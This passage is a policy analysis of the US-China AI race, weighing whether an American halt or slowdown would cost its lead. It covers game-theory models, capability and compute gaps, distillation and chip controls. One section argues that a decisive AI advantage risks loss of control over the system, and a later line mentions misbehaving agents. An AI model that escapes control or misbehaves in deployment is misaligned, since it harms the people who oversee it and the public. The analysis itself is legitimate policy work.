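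Sankar and Brose both warn against falling behind, but their warnings have to be tested with different evidence. Sankar's concerns influence over technical standards, which a country can win back, and we can follow that contest by looking at whose models the world uses. If Brose is right, a country can't recover from even one mistake, and we could check that only with evidence about how fast AI improves itself.

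Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) falls between the two. Anthropic worries that the Chinese Communist Party could use the best AI for military advantage over democracies and for repression, which has so far depended on human enforcers. It considers the word "race" misleading because there is no finish line after which one side has conclusively won. But it expects a lead in compute to grow into a lasting lead in AI.

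The first premise is open to doubt. Chinese companies would surely go on developing AI, but they might not be pursuing superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says that China does not yet appear bent on racing to build it. But soon after the 2025 statement on superintelligence, Alibaba's chief executive announced a roadmap towards it, with more than $53 billion in investment. A company's roadmap is weaker evidence than a government programme, but it makes it hard to assume that China would stop if America did.

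Few advocates spell out the fourth premise, which needs some arithmetic. Katzke and Futerman (2024) give an example in *The Manhattan Trap*. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that, if it holds back, China will build one and either lose control of it or dominate the United States. If those outcomes are equally bad for America, a government that cares only about its own survival should build. It should hold back if it puts the chance of China building one below 10%, or if it considers human extinction much worse than Chinese domination. The fourth premise could therefore be true for one official and false for another who has read the same intelligence.

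### Four kinds of lead

A country can be behind in AI in several ways. The capability lead is how many months a follower's best model trails the leader's, and the compute lead is the ratio of the leader's AI computing power to the follower's. A country can also be behind in use, when its companies and public services get less out of AI, or in military application, when its armed forces do.

A halt in frontier development affects these leads differently. It immediately stops the country from extending its capability lead. But the country keeps its existing chips, and its companies and armies can keep finding uses for the models they have.

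Anthropic divides the competition into four "fronts": the intelligence of the best models, adoption at home, distribution around the world, and resilience, meaning political stability while the economy changes. It considers intelligence the most important front and compute essential to all four. It uses two scenarios for 2028 to illustrate how the fronts are related.

In the first scenario, the United States has tightened its controls on chips, made distillation harder and promoted American AI abroad. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. If an American lab makes a breakthrough in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030, so democracies have time to set rules. Chinese companies sell AI to few countries outside a small group of autocracies, and Washington can use its lead to bargain with Beijing over AI governance.

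In the second scenario, the United States has left the loopholes open. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and Beijing has deployed them faster across its economy and armed forces. Chinese data centres run cheaper, second-tier models for much of the world. Chinese hackers have got further into American infrastructure.

The best models are still American in Anthropic's second scenario, even though the paper's introduction warns that China might overtake America there. The harm comes from a narrow capability lead combined with slower use. A country could therefore suffer much of what Anthropic fears without halting development, by making poor use of its models. American companies keep developing frontier models in both scenarios. The paper argues for export controls, and it supports the case against a halt only indirectly, by describing the harm a smaller lead might cause.

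### What a decisive advantage would require

In the most serious version of the third premise, the winner would gain a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of this as an advantage that lets its holder achieve "complete world domination". They point out that losing the race is much less frightening without such an advantage, because other countries can resist the winner together and may catch up in time.

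Katzke and Futerman set two conditions. First, AI must bring a sudden leap in military power, since rivals could match a gradual improvement or see it coming and interfere. Second, AI must overcome nuclear deterrence, because a country that can still destroy the leader's cities doesn't have to submit.

Brose expects that rivals will be unable to catch the leader, because better AI builds better AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that being months behind "could mean being permanently left behind". *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, quotes the passage. We can test this argument with the earlier illustration of recursive self-improvement, in which the first round takes six months and each later round takes 70% as long as the one before. Suppose a rival follows the same path six months later. The leader is one round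 ahead after six months, three ahead after about 15 months (four rounds to one), and four ahead after about 18 months (six rounds to two).

The gap in ability grows, although the follower is never more than six months behind. The follower still reaches every level the leader reached, and it catches up if progress hits a physical limit. So self-improvement alone does not make a lead permanent. The leader would also need to extend its lead beyond six months, perhaps because it has more chips, or use those six months to stop the follower. Anthropic's argument relies on the leader having more chips, because more compute allows more of the experiments that improve algorithms.

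Followers can also catch up by copying the leader. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, AI companies generally reach level two or three on a five-level security scale, while keeping out the best-resourced governments takes level five. A government that steals a model's weights gets most of the leader's progress at once. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories have stayed close partly through distillation and access to chips abroad. It believes the United States can close off both routes, but so far the laboratories have kept catching up. In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) consider it plausible that the second mover could have the advantage. Copying would matter less if the decisive phase lasted only weeks, or if the thief had too few chips to run the stolen model.

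A country with even a large lead in AI capability still has to turn it into military power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that this usually happens slowly. On this view, armies still need large numbers of drones and other weapons, and robotics has progressed more slowly than software. Anthropic disagrees and says a government could field a new capability in "weeks, not years". That is believable for finding software vulnerabilities, which the model does mostly by itself, but much less believable for anything that a factory has to build.

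Nuclear deterrence is the most difficult obstacle to a decisive advantage from AI. AI might undermine it by finding submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by creating a missile defence that lets nothing through. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such attempts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Rendall and colleagues answer that people guessing what a superintelligence could do may be like gorillas guessing how humans could defeat them. Their argument is a good reason not to rule out a decisive advantage, but not a reason for a government to count on one.

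Rivals may also try to stop the leader rather than wait. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, distinguish dominance below the nuclear level from a "strategic monopoly", and expect states to deter a bid for dominance by threatening sabotage, which could range from a cyberattack on a training run to a strike on a data centre. A reader of *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post introducing their paper, objected that cyberattacks disable their targets for days or weeks at most and that there are dozens of large data centre sites. Physical attacks would do more damage, but Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a country going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. They think it might if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way, since the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962.

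If threats of sabotage work, they also protect a country that has halted, because it could threaten a rival's data centres. Being behind would then be dangerous but not hopeless. If such threats don't work, the third premise is stronger.

To gain a decisive advantage, the leading country would need very rapid AI self-improvement, protection from theft and sabotage, and a way to overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrent, all at the same time. That is possible but unlikely to follow from a lead of a few months. A serious advantage in hacking or intelligence gathering is much more likely and may be reason enough to care who leads, but it doesn't support the claim that a country that falls behind has lost forever.

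### The race as a game

Advocates of racing often describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Two countries each choose whether to hold back or race without knowing what the other will do. The table below uses numbers from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, though only how each country's payoffs rank matters. The first figure in each cell is country A's payoff and the second is country B's.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
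|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, although both would have preferred 3. An agreement to hold back would not last, because each side gains by breaking it.

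Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with a payoff of 2 for a mutual race and lower it to 1 to reflect the dangers of racing. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Escaping the dilemma requires lowering the payoff of 4 that a country gets by racing while its rival holds back. In the next table, that payoff is 2 and the others are unchanged.

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
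| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. A now does best by holding back if B does too, so an agreement can last, but A should still race if B races. The dispute over which game describes AI is about whether winning alone would be better than nobody winning.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* derives the risk of losing control above which building AI alone is worse than nobody building it. Let *W* be the value of winning with an AI that the winner controls, *D* the size of the loss if the winner loses control, and *q* the chance of that loss. If nobody builds, both sides get zero. A country that builds alone expects (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, which is below zero when *q* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*). If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, any risk above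 10% turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. A commenter on the post objected that leaders may not weigh things this way, since someone who hopes that AI will cure ageing could value winning about as much as survival.

Abraham and colleagues find a similar condition for a choice closer to pacing, in which each country develops AI either at a normal pace or at a faster, riskier one. Being first is worth *A*, being second is worth *B*, and *x* is the chance that a country at the normal pace still beats a rival that speeds up. If either country speeds up, both lose *c*. Speeding up alone is worthwhile only if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*. With *A* at 10, *B* at 2 and *x* at 25%, the left side is 2, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is 1 and a stag hunt if *c* is 3. Anything that raises *B*, such as a promise to share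 the benefits, therefore makes restraint easier.

Neither table supports a unilateral halt, because in both a country that expects its rival to race should race too. The stag hunt supports a mutual or conditional halt, but only if each side is confident enough that the other will halt. The worse it is to be the only one who stopped, the more confident each side needs to be. With the stag hunt payoffs above, a country should halt if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same.

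Katzke and Futerman, who call the game a trust dilemma, use payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for restraint alone. With those numbers, a country does better by holding back if it is more than about 11% sure that its rival will too. This fits their view that verification could be far from perfect. But they treat being left behind as only slightly worse than a mutual race. If it were worth −80 instead of 0, the country would need to be about 91% sure. People who fear falling behind more than anything can therefore accept that the race is a stag hunt and still refuse to stop without very good inspections.

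### How the number of racers and their information affect safety

The tables leave out how careful each racer is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus that team's safety level. A team's payoff is 1 if it builds the AI without a disaster, 1 − *e* if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

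The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas with *μ* set to 2. At that value, differences in capability matter up to twice as much as differences in safety.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
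| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams make the race more dangerous here because each one is less likely to win. A team that cuts its precautions risks ruining a victory it would have had anyway, and with five teams such a victory is less likely. Lower enmity between teams makes the race safer because each team minds losing less.

More surprisingly, the race in this model is always at least as safe when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, as when they know more. Knowing that it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, gives a team a reason to take risks. The other patterns have exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, adding teams can make the race safer. When enmity and *μ* are both low, it can also be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

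This is a problem for proposals that laboratories publish how fast they are progressing. Those figures help governments and might support an agreement, but they also let each company see how close its rivals are. Armstrong and colleagues recognise this and note that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach. Their model has no option to halt, and in it a disaster is never worse than a hated rival's victory.

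*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that each choose whether to race or to pause and make their AI safe. If a country that races wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, and the harm from a catastrophe can be many times the value of winning. The paper's formulas give three ranges for the case where the countries are level, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. Both countries race if the harm is less than about 1.6 times the value of winning. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt, where each does best to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Above 8.9 times, each should pause even if the other races.

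In that last range, a unilateral pause serves a country's own interest. But a country that pauses in this model can still win the race, so its pause is closer to careful development than to a halt.

### The danger in winning

Katzke and Futerman's main objection to racing is that if AI is powerful enough to make losing fatal, as supporters of racing believe, then it is also powerful enough to make winning dangerous. They identify three dangers.

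The first is war, because a rival that expects to end up at America's mercy has strong reason to attack the project before it is finished. Rivals might not attack if they did not understand the stakes, but then they would not be racing. The United States could try to keep the project secret, but the data centres and power stations would be hard to hide. Rivals might also hold back because they still expected to win, which would mean the race was close.

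The second danger is loss of control. A system that can defeat a great power's armed forces can presumably defeat those of the country that built it. And since a decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in ability, researchers would have very little time to adapt their methods of control. The third danger is that, even if the system obeys, the few officials or executives who control it could use it to take power, because they would have the same advantage over other Americans as America would have over China. That could end the liberal democracy the race was meant to defend.

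This objection is strong against anyone who assumes that winning would make a country safe. It is weaker as a defence of a unilateral halt, because if China would build the system anyway, the danger of losing control remains and America has less influence over it. It is also weaker against people who expect only a modest advantage, such as Sankar, whose fears do not require AI that can defeat armies.

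Supporters of racing can reply that a safety-minded leader can use its lead to be cautious. A country that is a year ahead can stop for nine months to test its systems and still be first. Anthropic makes a similar argument. It warns that a close race would push companies to release models without prudent safety measures and make governments reluctant to regulate, and it says a large lead would give democracies "breathing room". Amodei's plan for pacing frontier AI development while tightening controls on chips follows the same reasoning.

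The race models partly support it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 1, a lead of 0.3 leaves a 70% chance of disaster, and a lead of 1 leaves none. Roussel and colleagues find a similar effect. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2, on a scale where racing against a rival that pauses is worth 0.15. If both race, the leader wins 88% of the time and the chance of catastrophe is 15%. If the leader pauses while the follower races, the leader still wins 62% of the time and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 6%. When a catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as winning is good, the leader does best to pause and the follower does best to race, a situation Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion".

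But the reply depends on several assumptions. The lead has to be long enough to solve the safety problems, and nobody knows how long that is. The leader has to notice when its systems become too dangerous to develop further. It also has to keep its lead while it waits, which is difficult if the follower can steal the model or attack the project. If, as Katzke and Futerman think, China would tolerate an American project only while it expected to win, the American lead would be too small to allow for that wait.

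Racing to gain the lead also leaves less time for caution. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. The follower can still build an unsafe system once the lead is gone, so by then the leader must have found a way to defend against it or to make an agreement.

Above all, the leader must be willing to slow down at some point, even though every warning about falling behind will still apply then. Someone who plans to slow down later already accepts that caution can be worth losing some of the lead, and disagrees with supporters of slowing down mainly about when and how much. Brose told his interviewer that America must be as careful "as humanly possible, but we cannot slow down", which rules out giving up any of the lead for caution.

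## How large the American lead is, and what a halt would do to it

A country with a larger lead can give up more of it without falling behind. Published estimates of the American capability lead over China range from under two months to more than a year, partly because Chinese laboratories improve in bursts and partly because the estimators test different abilities.

### The capability lead

Epoch AI has the longest consistent series of measurements of the American lead. Every model at the top of its capabilities index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have reached the same scores an average of seven months later. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

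Release dates account for some of that variation. In July 2025 Alibaba released a Qwen3 model that scored 145.3 on the index. Google and OpenAI had reached about that level in late March and mid-April, so China was three to four months behind. Several strong Chinese models came out between then and early December (Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2), but they scored about the same, so by mid-December the gap had grown to about eight months. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a Substack post, explains that one can measure the gap from the nearest American model below the Chinese score, from the nearest one above it, or from smooth lines fitted to both countries' results. Its author prefers the smooth lines because they are less sensitive to the timing of individual releases.

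The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's confidence interval for the Qwen3 model runs from 141.9 to 148.4. Epoch AI reports that the top score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the interval spans more than five months of progress, which is most of the estimated American lead.

In a newer comparison, Epoch AI found that open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, lagged closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, between January and May 2026. At the trend rate of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take about seven months. Both figures can hold only if the leading models had recently been improving about 1.7 times as fast as the trend. A lead can therefore shrink in months while the gap in ability stays the same, and anyone who reports only the months will wrongly think that China is catching up.

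The US government's tests showed a longer gap. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. CAISI (2026) used a method from school examinations that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty, and treats the chance of success as depending on the difference between them. V4 matched OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old, whereas DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with American models that were two months old.

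The choice of tests explains most of the disagreement. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. They scored 44% and 78% on PortBench, a programming test whose tasks CAISI keeps private, and 32% and 71% on a set of hacking challenges. Developers can train towards public tests, deliberately or not, so the private ones deserve more trust. CAISI also chose its tests before it saw the results. But it belongs to a government with a stake in the answer, and it gave hacking as much weight as mathematics, where the two models were nearly level.

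News reports often express the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com story. Qi cites 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives about 3%. These percentages are nearly useless for judging the effect of a halt. GPT-5.5 and V4 were six points apart on GPQA-Diamond, yet on CAISI's overall scale GPT-5.5 had about 12 times the odds of solving a given task. If V4 had a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance. Scores also bunch together near the top of an easy test, so a percentage gap can shrink as the test ages even if China isn't catching up.

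In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding on the comparison site Arena. Results like this one gave Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) its headline. A week later, the British and American testing institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached between 28 and 29. On 41 tasks attacking the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, it never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times. China was thus still well behind at hacking, which matters more to national security than building web pages does.

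Public scores also leave out unreleased models. *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a forum post, calculates a gap of under two months from the index kept by Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, on which Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) scored 54 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 (February) scored 53. But the post adds that Anthropic already had Mythos in February, while Moonshot probably released K2.6 within weeks of finishing it, and that this alone puts the true gap at about six months. The comparison should include unreleased models, because a halt would freeze the best models companies hold, released or not. A reasonable estimate of the general American lead in mid-2026 is six to eight months, with considerable uncertainty in both directions.

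### The compute lead

The lead in chips is much larger. Parrack's *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (2026), an analysis for the research group Forethought, puts the ratio in October 2026 at about 9 to 1. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the American share of compute at 77% and the Chinese share at 12%, a ratio of 6.4 to 1. Smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad are the hardest to count, so the real ratio could be lower than either figure.

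China cannot soon close this gap with its own factories. According to an analysis of company plans cited by Anthropic, the chips Huawei makes will have 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* explains that China lags because the Chinese chipmaker SMIC gets fewer working chips from each wafer, gets worse performance from them, and lacks the extreme-ultraviolet machines that only one company, in the Netherlands, knows how to build.

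Laboratories need compute for experiments and for serving customers as well as for training, so the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) predicted that the capability gap would widen as chip controls took effect. Test scores show no clear sign of this, although Tang Jie, who runs the Chinese laboratory Zhipu, has said that the gap may be growing. By one rule of thumb, a tenfold advantage in compute is worth a lead of one to two years. The measured lead is about half that, so Chinese laboratories must be making up for their lack of chips in some other way. If they are doing it by copying American laboratories, they would slow down when the Americans stopped.

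### The arithmetic of a halt

Suppose the United States leads China by seven months, both countries normally progress at the same rate, and the United States halts for twelve months. If China's progress does not depend on American work, China ends the halt five months ahead. If half of its progress depends on American models and papers, and that half stops during the halt, China makes only six months of progress and the United States is still one month ahead.

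If the leader halts for *H* months with a lead of *L* months, and a share *d* of the rival's progress depends on the leader, the lead afterwards is *L* − (1 − *d*)*H*. This is zero when *d* = 1 − *L*/*H*. For a seven-month lead and a one-year halt, that value of *d* is 42%. It rises to 67% if the lead is only four months, and to 71% if the lead is seven months but the halt lasts two years.

The formula understates the risk of a halt. A laboratory seven months behind has not yet absorbed the last seven months of American work. If American companies stopped, their existing models would still be on sale and their papers would still be online, so Chinese laboratories could keep copying at the usual rate until they caught up. Their dependence on American work would slow them only after that. The table shows the American lead, in months, after a halt that begins with a seven-month lead. A minus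 sign means China is ahead.

| Chinese dependence | 6-month halt, copying stops at once | 6-month halt, copying continues until level | 12-month halt, copying stops at once | 12-month halt, copying continues until level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | −5 | −5 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 1 | −2 | −3.8 |
| 50% | 4 | 1 | 1 | −2.5 |
| 75% | 5.5 | 1 | 4 | −1.3 |

A halt shorter than the lead leaves the United States ahead in every case. After a longer halt, it stays ahead only if rivals stop copying American models early. Companies could partly prevent this copying by withdrawing their best models from sale or not releasing new ones, since a rival can't train on the outputs of a model it can't use, but they would lose a good deal of revenue.

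The table also gives every month equal weight. If AI is speeding up AI research, more progress would be possible in the last months of a halt than in the first, and a rival that had caught up by then would benefit.

### How much China depends on American work

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, argue that people should ask what the gap would be if the United States slowed down. They separate what Chinese laboratories produce from their own chips, talent and data from what they get from America. The second group includes smuggled chips, distillation, training environments bought from American suppliers, espionage, researchers who return home, and help from American models in doing research.

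A halt would end only some of the American contribution. Smuggled chips would still work, and returning researchers would keep what they know. The dependence in the formula is therefore smaller than the total contribution, perhaps much smaller.

Distillation is the best documented part of it. According to Anthropic, Chinese laboratories open thousands of fraudulent accounts to evade its restrictions and harvest its models' answers. Anthropic has an interest in this claim, since it sells those models and wants tighter controls, but an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet also called distillation a "back door" on which the country's laboratories rely. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models. Analysts told Osmonbekov that efficiency gains at Chinese laboratories also explained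 some of the country's progress.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) is the most careful attempt to work out how much distillation helps. It considers a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute. (Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined.) Such a laboratory can invent better methods, reproduce the leader's, or train on the leader's outputs.

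A poorer laboratory probably has no advantage in inventing new techniques, because testing ideas takes compute and a richer laboratory can also pay more for talent. Laboratories can reproduce each other's work quickly. A small academic team came close to matching AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months, and several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. But a copier still needs perhaps three months for a new training run, while the leader moves on. Leaders copy too. DeepSeek's papers are public, and others now use techniques it invented.

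Training on the leader's outputs, called distillation, helps a follower most. The Olmo 3 model, which used distillation among other methods, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data. People distilled DeepSeek's R1 model with about 4 billion tokens (fragments of text), and MiniMax may have got 100 billion from Claude. The essay's tentative conclusion is that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold, but not tenfold. The follower's model still has to learn some kinds of reasoning by trial and error, which takes the follower's own compute.

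None of this gives a value for *d*. If distillation saves a laboratory several times its compute, it contributes substantially to how capable Chinese models are today. But a halt would slow Chinese laboratories only if they also needed a constant supply of *better* American models to keep improving. *America First*, a Substack post, argues that an American slowdown might slow China too, but admits that this is speculation without much evidence. It calls for measuring how much of each foreign release comes from the public abilities of American models. Without that measurement, the seven-month gap is consistent both with Chinese laboratories improving equally fast on their own and with their relying on American models to keep up.

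Chinese laboratories may also depend on one another. *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* cites people in the industry who say that DeepSeek publishes a strong base model and the other companies close the remaining gap with further training. If so, an American halt would leave much of what they rely on in place, as long as DeepSeek could keep improving its base model without American help.

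If a spy stole a model's weights, neither the size of the American lead nor the effect of a halt on it would matter. The possibility of theft weakens the case for a halt and the case for racing about equally, since neither can rely much on a lead that a spy can copy.

### Forethought's case for pacing

Parrack assumes that slowing AI development is good for safety and asks whether the United States could do it without losing its lead. He is discussing a slower pace, not a halt. For example, a cap might limit the compute that laboratories spend on research, but they would go on deploying AI. His argument has five steps.

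1. The United States has about nine times China's compute, and one leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart.
2. Extra compute speeds up research, though less than proportionally. A 3.5-fold advantage might make research 1.9 times as fast when the two sides' models are equally good.
3. An American laboratory could therefore match its rival's speed with a fraction of its compute. It could also spend twice as much on research as the rival, still pull ahead, and put the rest into safety and security.
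4. Even if the models ended up equal, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers, enough for several defenders against every Chinese attacker.
5. If China put half of its compute into research, the United States could match that and have about 17 times as much as China left for everything else.

The last figure follows from subtraction. If China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9, and each uses 0.5 for research, China has 0.5 left and the United States has 8.5, which is 17 times as much.

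The second step, from 3.5 to 1.9, is the least certain. It takes a square root, which assumes that a laboratory with half its research compute still works at about 71% of its former speed. Tadepalli's model of research, in which compute has an exponent of 0.45, gives a similar advantage of about 1.8. But both are guesses about how research works. If some experiments have to run one after another, the advantage is smaller, and a company that slows down gives up more than it expects.

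The square root also shows why the argument does not extend to a halt. The first cuts in research compute slow research only a little because they remove the least useful experiments, but each further cut of the same size slows it more. At zero compute, research stops, and the country can't match its rival's speed.

If American laboratories did research 1.9 times as fast and nobody copied anything, the lead would grow by nearly six months every year. Epoch AI's series shows nothing like that. One possible explanation is that copying makes up the difference. Another is that the compute advantage is new, but Epoch AI guesses in its essay that the gap in compute has not changed much. If copying is the explanation, Chinese laboratories' own research accounts for about 53% of their pace (1/1.9), and the other 47% comes from somewhere else, presumably mostly from America.

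That is slightly above the break-even figure of 42%, but both the inference and the estimate behind it are rough. If the true speed advantage were 1.5, the dependence would be 33%. If copying continues until the two sides are level, a twelve-month halt would leave the United States about 2.6 months behind. It would then catch up in less than six months, because its laboratories would work faster than Chinese ones with nobody left to copy. On these numbers, a year's halt need not end the American lead permanently, provided that nothing decisive happens while China is ahead and that researchers and funding remain available. Investors probably would not keep funding data centres for a product that Congress had outlawed, so the advantage that makes recovery possible would shrink.

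Copying also causes trouble for pacing. Suppose American laboratories work at half speed for a year, and copying of new American work slows in proportion. The seven-month lead would shrink to one month if rivals' progress does not depend on copying, or to four months if half of it does. The United States would still be ahead, but in his third step Parrack promises a lead that holds or grows, and for that the companies would have to stop distillation and theft. He expects pacing to give them time to improve their security. That would help if they used the time for security, which they have not worked on enough so far.

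The fourth step accounts for the number of chips but not how well people use them. Nine times the compute means nine times the workers only if each worker needs the same amount of compute, and Chinese developers have worked hard on efficiency. V4 cost less than the most comparable American model on five of CAISI's seven cost comparisons. Having more workers may not decide a cyber conflict either, because an attacker needs only one of the entrances a defender has to protect. Much of America's compute also serves paying customers around the world, and a government could not easily reassign it to national defence except in an emergency.

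Parrack is more persuasive when he says that speed causes its own setbacks. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. A slower schedule would recover part of the lost time if it prevented some of these failures. But nobody has shown that it would have prevented them, and this is one company's experience over one summer.

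### What ordinary safety rules cost

The safety laws that legislators actually pass would cost far less than pacing. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten in late 2025, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated the cost of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law. The three mostly require companies to publish their safety policies, test for catastrophic abilities and report the results.

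Alexander put the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run safety tests on AI models, at $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a company to do the same work, which is about 0.1% of the $25 billion or more needed to train a next-generation model. People at AI companies told him that delay and complexity would raise the total to perhaps 1% of training costs. He added another 1% for outside audits and chips that report their location, which he expected to be required next. If the total is 2%, a country that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best could still train one 9.8 times as large.

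The rule of thumb that a tenfold compute lead is worth one to two years also comes from Alexander. By that conversion, a 2% loss is worth three to six days. Even if he were wrong by a factor of ten, the loss would be a month or two, and it would still be hard to oppose the least burdensome of these rules on the ground that China will win.

The estimate covers tests whose results a company only has to report. A rule that lets a regulator block a release could cause months of delay each time the regulator used it, so the total delay would depend on how often models fail. Alexander does not claim that his figure applies to a halt. He points out that most people who want a halt want it to be mutual, and he accepts that stronger rules could one day slow American AI enough to make the warning about China relevant.

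### Chip controls

Selling chips to China would shrink the American lead much more than safety rules would. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. If the US government allowed sales of the advanced chips then under discussion, the ratio would fall to about 2 to 1. He finds it strange that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules also support those sales.

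Chinese companies have gained substantial access to restricted chips despite the controls. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, trained their flagship models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites. That was legal because the rules covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. The November 2026 rule on remote access closes much of this gap.

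The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all overseas access. If this slowed all Chinese laboratories to half speed, China would advance six months during a twelve-month American halt, and the United States would keep one month of its lead even if nobody in China copied anything. Dependence of 50% would have the same result, but the slowdown is easier to bring about because a government can enforce a chip rule but can't make rivals need its research.

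It would be unwise to rely on the Moonshot evidence, because Moonshot is one company, longer intervals may bring larger improvements, and a licence requirement is milder than losing access entirely. Chips already in China would also keep working. Controls would therefore do more to protect the American lead during a halt of about a year than during one of five or ten years, by which time Chinese factories may have caught up. Alexander reports that Beijing expects catching up to take about ten years.

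A halt would also put pressure on export controls. If American laboratories stopped training, they would need fewer chips, so Nvidia would have more to sell and stronger reasons to lobby for permission to sell to China. Used chips would also get cheaper for smugglers. If Congress imposed a halt without changing export policy, Chinese rivals might do their next training runs on chips that American companies had bought. The laboratories could use some of their chips for safety research, but probably not most of them.

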